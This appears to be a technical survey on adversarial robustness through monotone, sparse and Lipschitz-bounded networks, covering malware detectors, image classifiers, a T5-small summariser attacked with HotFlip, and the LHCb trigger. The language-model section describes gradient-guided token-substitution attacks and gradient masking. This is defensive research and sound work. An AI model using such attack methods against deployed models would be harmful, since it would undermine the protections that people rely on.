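The last layer can't turn this increase into a lower score, so adding strings never helps the attacker. The encoder and the small network don't have to be monotone, because adding a string doesn't affect how they process the others. MalSets therefore has more freedom than a network whose weights must all be non-negative.

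Herzog and colleagues tested it on Hypercube, a dataset of 224,965 apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malware. They trained on apps from 2021, updated each detector every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024. About 85% of the distinct strings in the test period did not appear in the training year.

The attacks inserted up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps into each malware sample. One attacker chose fragments blindly at random, and another chose randomly among fragments that add features the detector can see. EvadeDroid kept a fragment only if it lowered the score, AdvDroidZero used the detector's answers to guide its search, and a white-box attacker always picked the most effective fragment. The table shows how often each attack hid malware that the detector had flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of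 flagged apps that are malware and the share of malware that the detector flags:

| Detector | Clean F1 | Blind random | Informed random | EvadeDroid | AdvDroidZero | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin (ordinary network) | 37.5% | 49.5% | 76.8% | 99.4% | 30.2% | 100% |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 43.6% | 49.2% | 97.0% | 99.9% | 46.3% | 100% |
| MalSets without the monotone last layer | 48.1% | 46.9% | 54.1% | 71.0% | 31.7% | 96.5% |
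| DeepDrebin with non-negative weights | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the proof, so the attacks are mainly a test of whether the software works as intended. The F1 scores are the real experimental result. MalSets scores 14.5 points higher than the monotone trees, but its monotone last layer lowers F1 by almost ten points, and DRMD is more accurate on unattacked apps. Herzog and colleagues call MalSets's performance state-of-the-art, which is true among monotone detectors and under attack, but not on clean data.

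MalSets does better than other monotone detectors partly because it reads every string. If a harmless app has all the features that a monotone detector reads in a malware sample, the detector must score the app at least as high as the malware. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of malware when the detector used a vocabulary of 10,000 strings, but for only 3% when it read every string.

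Ordinary detectors recover some robustness if analysts label the attacked apps and retrain on them. In one such test, the version of MalSets without the monotone layer had an F1 of 36.7%, close to MalSets's 38.4%. When attackers also modified their apps enough to keep them from being selected for labelling, the F1 of the version without the monotone layer fell to 30.3%, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%.

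All of this assumes that attackers only add strings. Attackers can also remove or disguise features, but Herzog and colleagues leave this out of scope and describe removal that preserves the malware's function as an open problem. Taking the maximum could make MalSets sensitive to such changes, because a single string sets each channel's value. In the earlier example, removing the first string lowers the first channel from 0.9 to 0.2. The guarantee also doesn't cover poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data.

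### Monotone neurons in an image classifier

Liu and colleagues report that monotonicity also improves robustness on images. They used 30 steps of PGD to attack their MNIST classifiers, which distinguish pairs of digits. The monotone and unconstrained networks had almost the same clean accuracy, but the monotone ones were more accurate under attack at every perturbation size tested.

The corner argument doesn't explain this result. The class probabilities are monotone in two neurons inside the network, but the convolutional layers that compute those neurons from the pixels aren't constrained to be monotone, so an attacker can change the pixels in whatever direction lowers one neuron's value and raises the other's.

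The attack was also fairly weak. Each step changed a pixel by 2/255, so 30 steps can move it by at most 0.235, less than the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues allowed on MNIST. Liu and colleagues reported neither a gradient-free attack nor a comparison with adversarial training. The experiment covers only three easy two-class tasks, so it is at most weak evidence that monotone neurons help.

### Monotone layers in a language model

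Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, tested the idea on T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters. They replaced its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, with versions that are monotone along chosen directions in the model's internal state. They left the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, unconstrained, so the model as a whole isn't monotone.

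They fine-tuned the model to summarise text and attacked it with HotFlip. This attack finds the five tokens where the loss has the largest gradient and replaces them with tokens that the gradient predicts will raise the loss most. The results cover 100 news articles:

| Model | Attack success | Average relative increase in loss | Average absolute increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5-small | 69% | 21.3% | 0.42 |
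| Fine-tuned, unconstrained | 63% | 16.2% | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned, monotone layers | 19% | 5.2% | 0.14 |

The paper's abstract gives the drop as 69% to 19%, but the fairer comparison is with the fine-tuned model's 63%. The monotone model's summaries were slightly worse, scoring 24.2 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human-written summary, compared with 25.0 for the unconstrained model.

An attack counts as a success if it makes performance more than 10% worse. Cooper and colleagues define this in one place by the drop in ROUGE-L and in another by the increase in loss, and the reported figures fit the loss definition. A relative threshold slightly favours the monotone model, because it starts with a higher loss. The averages imply starting losses of about 2.7 for the monotone model and 2.2 for the other, so an attack must add about 0.27 to the first or 0.22 to the second to succeed. This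 can't explain the whole difference in success rates, since the absolute increase in loss also fell by 60%. But raising the loss on a summary by 10% is very different from making a model produce harmful text. The paper claims better resistance to such jailbreaks but reports no test of them.

Gradient masking is a more serious concern. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the monotone layers help by pushing some neurons into flat parts of their activation function, where gradients shrink and give attacks like HotFlip less information. If so, HotFlip may be missing token changes that would still do damage. Their other attack searched for a short sequence of tokens that would disrupt any text, but it raised the loss by less than 1% on all three models, so it can't show whether the monotone layers prevent such damage or only hide it from HotFlip.

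A better check would try many replacements and measure the actual loss for each, without using gradients. Another would test the monotone model on the changed texts that fooled the unconstrained one. Cooper and colleagues repeated HotFlip with two more random seeds and got identical results, but they attacked the same trained models each time, so it is unclear whether a newly trained model would be equally robust.

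## Can one network be robust, sparse and monotone?

A single training problem can make a linear classifier robust, sparse and monotone. Researchers have built deeper networks that are monotone and provably robust, and others that are robust and sparse. No published experiment appears to have trained one network for all three properties and measured each of them.

### A linear model with all three

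Logistic regression computes a score w·x and turns it into a probability. For a label y of +1 or −1, its loss is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can lower y w·x by ε‖w‖₁. If no weight is negative, the score is monotone in every feature and ‖w‖₁ is simply the sum of the weights, so the worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε Σwᵢ))

Suppose w = (2, 1, 0), x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.9), y = +1 and ε = 0.1. The attacker lowers the score from 1.2 to 0.9, which raises the loss from 0.26 to 0.34.

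The exponent is linear in the weights, and log(1 + eᵗ) is a convex, increasing function of t, so the worst-case loss is convex. Requiring non-negative weights keeps the problem convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The formula also gives the exact worst-case loss, so no attack can produce a higher one.

The zero weights come from the ℓ1 penalty ε Σwᵢ. As with the weak features in Chalasani and colleagues' analysis, a weight stays at zero if the average of y xᵢ over the training examples is below ε. Here, though, each example counts in proportion to the probability that the model gives the wrong class under attack. Suppose a trial solution with ε = 0.1 leaves out three features whose averages are 0.4, 0.05 and −0.3. Raising the first feature's weight would lower the loss, so it belongs in the model, but the other two stay out. Without the sign constraint, training would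 give the last feature a negative weight, so monotonicity makes the model sparser here.

This agreement depends on the ℓ∞ budget. With an ℓ2 budget, the problem is still convex and the model still monotone, but the penalty no longer excludes weak features, so the feature with an average of 0.05 would enter the model too. A linear score also can't level off or let one feature change the effect of another; a network can do both, but its training problem is not convex.

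### Which constraints survive robust training

A constraint built into a network's weights holds whatever loss function is used in training. If a network uses |w| in place of each weight w, it is monotone for every value of w, so it stays monotone under adversarial training, gradient penalties and noise. A fixed pruning mask likewise keeps the network sparse, because it always multiplies the pruned weights by zero.

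Training trades a penalty off against the rest of the loss. Suppose the loss without the penalty is (w + 1)², which is lowest at a slope of w = −1, and a monotonicity penalty adds λw² when w is negative. The best slope is −1/(1 + λ), which is −0.5 for λ = 1 and −0.1 for λ = 9, but not zero for any finite λ. This may be why Liu and colleagues needed a margin in their penalty. An ℓ1 penalty on the weights can produce exact zeros, but the strength it needs depends on the rest of the loss. Switching from an ordinary loss to a robust one can therefore bring back violations or weights that the penalties had removed.

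The order of the steps matters too. Pruning a network with only non-negative weights leaves it monotone, because the pruned weights become zero, which is still non-negative. If monotonicity was instead proved after training, pruning can destroy it. The earlier example x + 3·ReLU(x − 0.44) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.46) is monotone, but removing its first neuron makes the slope −2 above 0.46. Verification, if used, should therefore be the last step.

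Gaussian smoothing preserves monotonicity. Let f be a monotone network, and let F(x) be the average of f(x + ξ) over Gaussian noise ξ. Suppose x′ is at least as large as x in every monotone feature and equal to it in the others. Adding the same noise to both preserves this relation, so f(x′ + ξ) ≥ f(x + ξ) for every ξ, and averaging gives F(x′) ≥ F(x). By the same argument, the share of noisy copies of x that a monotone yes-or-no classifier labels "yes" is also monotone. If f does not depend on a feature, neither does F.

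In practice, software estimates F from a limited number of draws. With 1,000 draws, an approval share near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so an applicant with a true share of 61% could get a lower estimate than a weaker applicant with 60%. Using the same draws for every applicant prevents this, because the inequality then holds for each draw.

### Lipschitz monotone networks

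A Lipschitz monotone network gets monotonicity and a robustness guarantee from the same bound. In *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, Nolte, Kitouni and Williams start with a network g whose partial derivatives all lie between −λ and λ. They then add λ times each feature that should raise the output:

f(x) = g(x) + λ Σxᵢ

where the sum covers only the chosen features. The derivative of f is between 0 and 2λ for a chosen feature, and still between −λ and λ for any other.

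They bound g by limiting the 1-norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest sum of absolute weights in any column. Each column holds the weights leaving one input. If the product of these norms over all layers is at most λ, and the activation function never magnifies a change in its input, then every partial derivative of g is at most λ in absolute value.

The choice of norm matters because g must be able to cancel the added slope. With the ℓ1 bound, each partial derivative of g can take any value between −λ and λ, independently of the others. An ℓ2 bound would limit the length of g's whole gradient to λ. With two chosen features, the gradient of f would be at least 0.41λ long everywhere, so f could never be flat in both features at once.

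ReLU causes a similar problem. A ReLU network whose layers have norms of at most 1 can't fit the function |x|, because inactive neurons reduce the slope and the other weights can't make up for it. Nolte and colleagues instead use GroupSort, which sorts neuron values within small groups. Sorting reorders the values without shrinking them, and unlike k-winners-take-all, it is continuous. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021), which describes an earlier version of the design, reports that GroupSort made small networks expressive enough for devices with limited resources.

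Suppose f has five features, two of them monotone, with λ = 1 and ε = 0.05. Each monotone feature can change the output by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, and each other feature by at most 0.05. The total change is at most 0.35, so an applicant who scores 0.4 above the threshold stays above it.

Monotonicity can tighten this bound. With the other features held fixed, the score falls most when both monotone features are lowered by 0.05, so one forward pass gives their exact worst-case effect. If the score falls by 0.04, the other three features can lower it by at most another 0.15, so the total drop is at most 0.19 instead of 0.35.

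The general limit is ελ(d + m) for d features, m of which are monotone. For a CIFAR image with no monotone pixels and ε = 8/255, the limit is about 96λ, so the guarantee suits tables with a few features much better than images.

Pruning g keeps both guarantees, because setting a weight to zero can't raise a 1-norm. But deleting all of a chosen feature's weights in g doesn't remove the feature from f, because the term λxᵢ still makes the output rise with that feature at a constant rate. To remove the feature entirely, an engineer must also delete λxᵢ from the sum.

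Nolte and colleagues compared their networks with Liu and colleagues' method, which combines a penalty with verification. The number of parameters is in brackets:

| Dataset | Penalty and verification | Lipschitz monotone | Lipschitz monotone, few features |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, accuracy | 68.8% (23,112) | 69.3% (37) | – |
| Loan Defaulter, accuracy | 65.2% (8,502) | 65.4% (753) | 65.3% (69) |
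| Chest X-rays, accuracy | 66.3% (12,792) | 70.0% (1,043) | – |
| Blog Feedback, error | 0.158 (8,492) | 0.160 (2,225) | 0.155 (177) |

The counts for the X-ray dataset exclude the much larger network that processes the images. On the other datasets, accuracy is nearly the same, but the Lipschitz monotone networks are far smaller.

The versions in the last column come closest to having all three properties. They are monotone, read only a few features and have a known Lipschitz bound. But Nolte and colleagues did not attack them or report how many test records the bound certifies. A trained network can satisfy the bound even if its scores are too close to the threshold to be certified. In another test, Lipschitz networks reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with random labels.

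### Selecting particle collisions at CERN

Nolte and colleagues developed the design for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Protons collide there 40 million times a second and produce far more data than anyone can store, so a system called a trigger selects which collisions to keep in real time. Physicists use LHCb to look for particles containing a beauty or charm quark, which typically travel about a centimetre before they decay. They want the trigger never to reject a candidate for travelling farther or having more sideways momentum, because the most unusual events may reveal new physics.

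In a simplified version with two features, an unconstrained network rejected candidates that had travelled unusually far. The monotone network detected particles that lived longer than a few picoseconds at a nearly uniform rate, but it lost a few per cent of overall efficiency. Monotone boosted trees also behaved as intended, but their jagged decision boundary can complicate later analysis.

At LHCb, robustness means protection against changing detector conditions rather than attackers. *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3* (2023) explains that the Lipschitz bound strictly limits how much a detector effect of a given size can change the network's response. LHCb was using the design to select data in 2022. According to *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (2023), these networks replaced the decision trees that the experiment's main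 heavy-quark triggers had used in earlier runs. The design is therefore fast and accurate enough for a very demanding task, but LHCb's experience provides little evidence about adversarial examples.

### Why non-negative weights simplify the Lipschitz constant

The simplest bound on an ordinary network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the layers' norms, which can be far too large. Combettes and Pesquet (2019) proved in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* that if no weight is negative, the norm of the product of the weight matrices is also a bound.

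This is because no path through a network with non-negative weights can cancel another. With signed weights, paths can cancel, so switching off a neuron can make the output more sensitive. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat when both neurons are active but has a slope of 1 when only the first is. When the weights are non-negative, switching off a neuron cannot increase sensitivity, so the network is most sensitive when every neuron is active. It then acts as a linear function whose matrix is the product of the weight matrices.

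Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and the next layer doubles the second. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the simple bound is 4. But no value is doubled twice, so the two layers combined have a norm of 2.

For signed weights, Combettes and Pesquet's sharper bound requires checking every combination of active and inactive neurons. Their random test networks with 16 hidden neurons each have 65,536 combinations, and the sharper bound was on average 45% of the simple one.

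The shortcut for non-negative weights requires an activation function that treats each neuron separately. Combettes and Pesquet give an example with positive weights but an activation that mixes neurons. The product of the weight matrices has a norm of 54.72, yet the network magnifies one perturbation by a factor of 58.18. Lipschitz monotone networks use GroupSort, which also mixes neurons, so the shortcut doesn't cover them.

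*Robust Deep Learning Methods Inspired by Signal Processing Algorithms* (Neacșu, 2023) uses the theorem to train networks that recognise hand gestures from muscle signals. After each update, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that none is negative and the norm of their product stays below a chosen limit. For seven gestures, the most precise version reached 95% accuracy with a Lipschitz constant of 0.95. A cruder way of imposing the limits reached the same accuracy with a constant of about 139,000.

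The constraints still lowered clean accuracy. The robust network that Neacșu chose for attack tests reached 92.95%, compared with 99.78% for the best conventional network. Neacșu reports that the robust network withstood attacks and sensor noise better. Non-negative weights also force every gesture's score to rise with every input feature, although there is no apparent reason that it should. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this unwanted monotonicity rather than the Lipschitz limit.

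Neacșu's experiments with convolutional networks show how costly non-negative weights can be on images:

| Dataset | Signed weights | Non-negative weights | ABBA network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.68% | 93.27% | 98.70% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.20% | 83.09% | 90.17% |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 98.86% | 67.30% | 99.08% |
| CelebA (faces, two classes) | 90.17% | 61.04% | 90.21% |

An ABBA network allows negative weights only in its first and last layers. It can carry both a value and its negative, so later layers can subtract without negative weights. This restores the accuracy and keeps a Lipschitz bound that is easy to compute, but the network is no longer monotone in the pixels.

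### Certified training and consistent signs

Certified training minimises a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, often computed by interval bound propagation, instead of the loss that an attack finds. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) showed that this pushes the weights towards consistent signs.

In a linear network with two layers, the true range of the outputs depends on |W₂W₁|, while the interval bounds use |W₂||W₁|, which ignores cancellation between paths. The two agree only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. Non-negative weights satisfy this condition, and so do some weights that include negative values. The condition is still very restrictive, because if the product is a d × d matrix and no weight is zero, a designer can freely choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of its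 d² entries, or 19 of 100 when d = 10.

Mao and colleagues define tightness as the width of the true range divided by the width of the interval bounds, so exact bounds have a tightness of 1. They compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with the same small convolutional network:

| Training | ε | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
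| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| Full interval bounds | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| Full interval bounds | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Full interval training lowered clean accuracy compared with PGD training, by 18 points at the smaller perturbation budget and 27 at the larger one. IBP-R uses interval bounds only as a mild penalty, and SABR applies them to a small box around an adversarial example. A network does not need consistent signs to be certified. At 2/255, IBP-R had the highest certified accuracy with a tightness of only 0.033, because a stronger verifier can prove robustness where interval bounds fail.

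Consistent signs are related to monotonicity but don't guarantee it. If every path from a feature to the output had the same sign, the output would be monotone in that feature, but training, rather than the designer, would determine whether it increased or decreased. In a ReLU network, Mao and colleagues' measure counts only the paths that are active at a given input, so the direction can vary between inputs. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a tightness of 1 everywhere except at zero, although it falls and then rises.

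Interval bounds are already exact for a network with non-negative weights and a single score, so certified training adds no further pressure on the signs of the weights. The designer has already restricted them to be non-negative to make the network monotone.

### Robustness and sparsity in one loss

Bertsimas, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2021), in *Holistic Deep Learning*, put robustness, sparsity and stability into a single loss:

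- For robustness, they add ρ times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient to each difference between class scores. For a linear model with two classes, this gives the exact worst-case logistic loss.
- For sparsity, they multiply each weight by a gate between 0 and 1 and penalise the sum of the gates. During training, they make the gates steeper until each is almost fully open or closed.
- For stability, they minimise the average loss on the hardest part of the training set, for instance the hardest 70%, so that the result depends less on which examples they happen to train on.

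They tested the method on 45 tabular datasets and three sets of images. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD, then the share of weights removed:

| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% / 49.6% / 0% | 91.8% / 78.7% / 0% | 70.1% / 26.7% / 0% |
| Robust | 99.3% / 78.4% / 0% | 92.0% / 81.1% / 0% | 70.1% / 27.1% / 0% |
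| Sparse | 99.1% / 42.6% / 16.1% | 91.4% / 80.8% / 36.2% | 69.8% / 27.3% / 28.7% |
| Robust and sparse | 99.2% / 74.7% / 27.9% | 92.1% / 86.9% / 26.6% | 69.2% / 27.4% / 47.2% |
| All three terms | 99.3% / 76.0% / 28.0% | 92.1% / 87.1% / 26.8% | 69.3% / 30.6% / 47.8% |

Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that sparsity and stability further improve robustness, but their image results are less consistent. Adding sparsity to robust training raised robust accuracy by almost six points on Fashion-MNIST but lowered it by almost four on MNIST. Training for robustness and stability without sparsity also reached 86.8% on Fashion-MNIST, so sparsity wasn't necessary for the gain. They also tuned each method separately for its average rank on four measures, so the methods may differ in more than their loss terms.

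The CIFAR-10 networks are not very robust. A budget of 0.01 is about 2.55/255, and Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalty gave far higher robust accuracy at 2/255 with a different network. The networks are also only moderately sparse, with at least half their weights remaining, whereas adversarial pruning often removes 90%. Training with all three terms took about 16 times as long as ordinary training.

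The tabular results varied widely. Bertsimas and colleagues built a decision tree that recommends a combination of terms for each dataset, and tested it on five held-out datasets. At ε = 0.1, the recommended combination raised robust accuracy from 15.1% to 64.6% on one dataset but only from 0% to 3.8% on another.

### The missing test of all three

Bertsimas and colleagues did not include monotonicity, but their method could accommodate it. The gates are never negative, so a non-negative weight stays non-negative when multiplied by a gate. A network with non-negative weights, trained with the same loss, would therefore be monotone by construction, and a forward pass at a corner of the allowed box would give its exact worst case.

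Other experiments also cover only two of the properties. Liu et al. and Cooper et al. attacked monotone networks but did not make them sparse. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that sparse networks can resist ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks better than dense ones until too few weights remain, but does not consider monotonicity.

Tabular data such as credit records would suit a joint test, because they have features with a known direction of effect and readers who benefit from a short list of inputs. The main unknown is how the losses in accuracy combine. In logistic regression they can overlap, since a weight that robust training has already set to zero causes no further loss when the designer also wants a sparse, monotone model. In a deep network they could add up, for example if pruning removes the neurons that a monotone network needs to level off.
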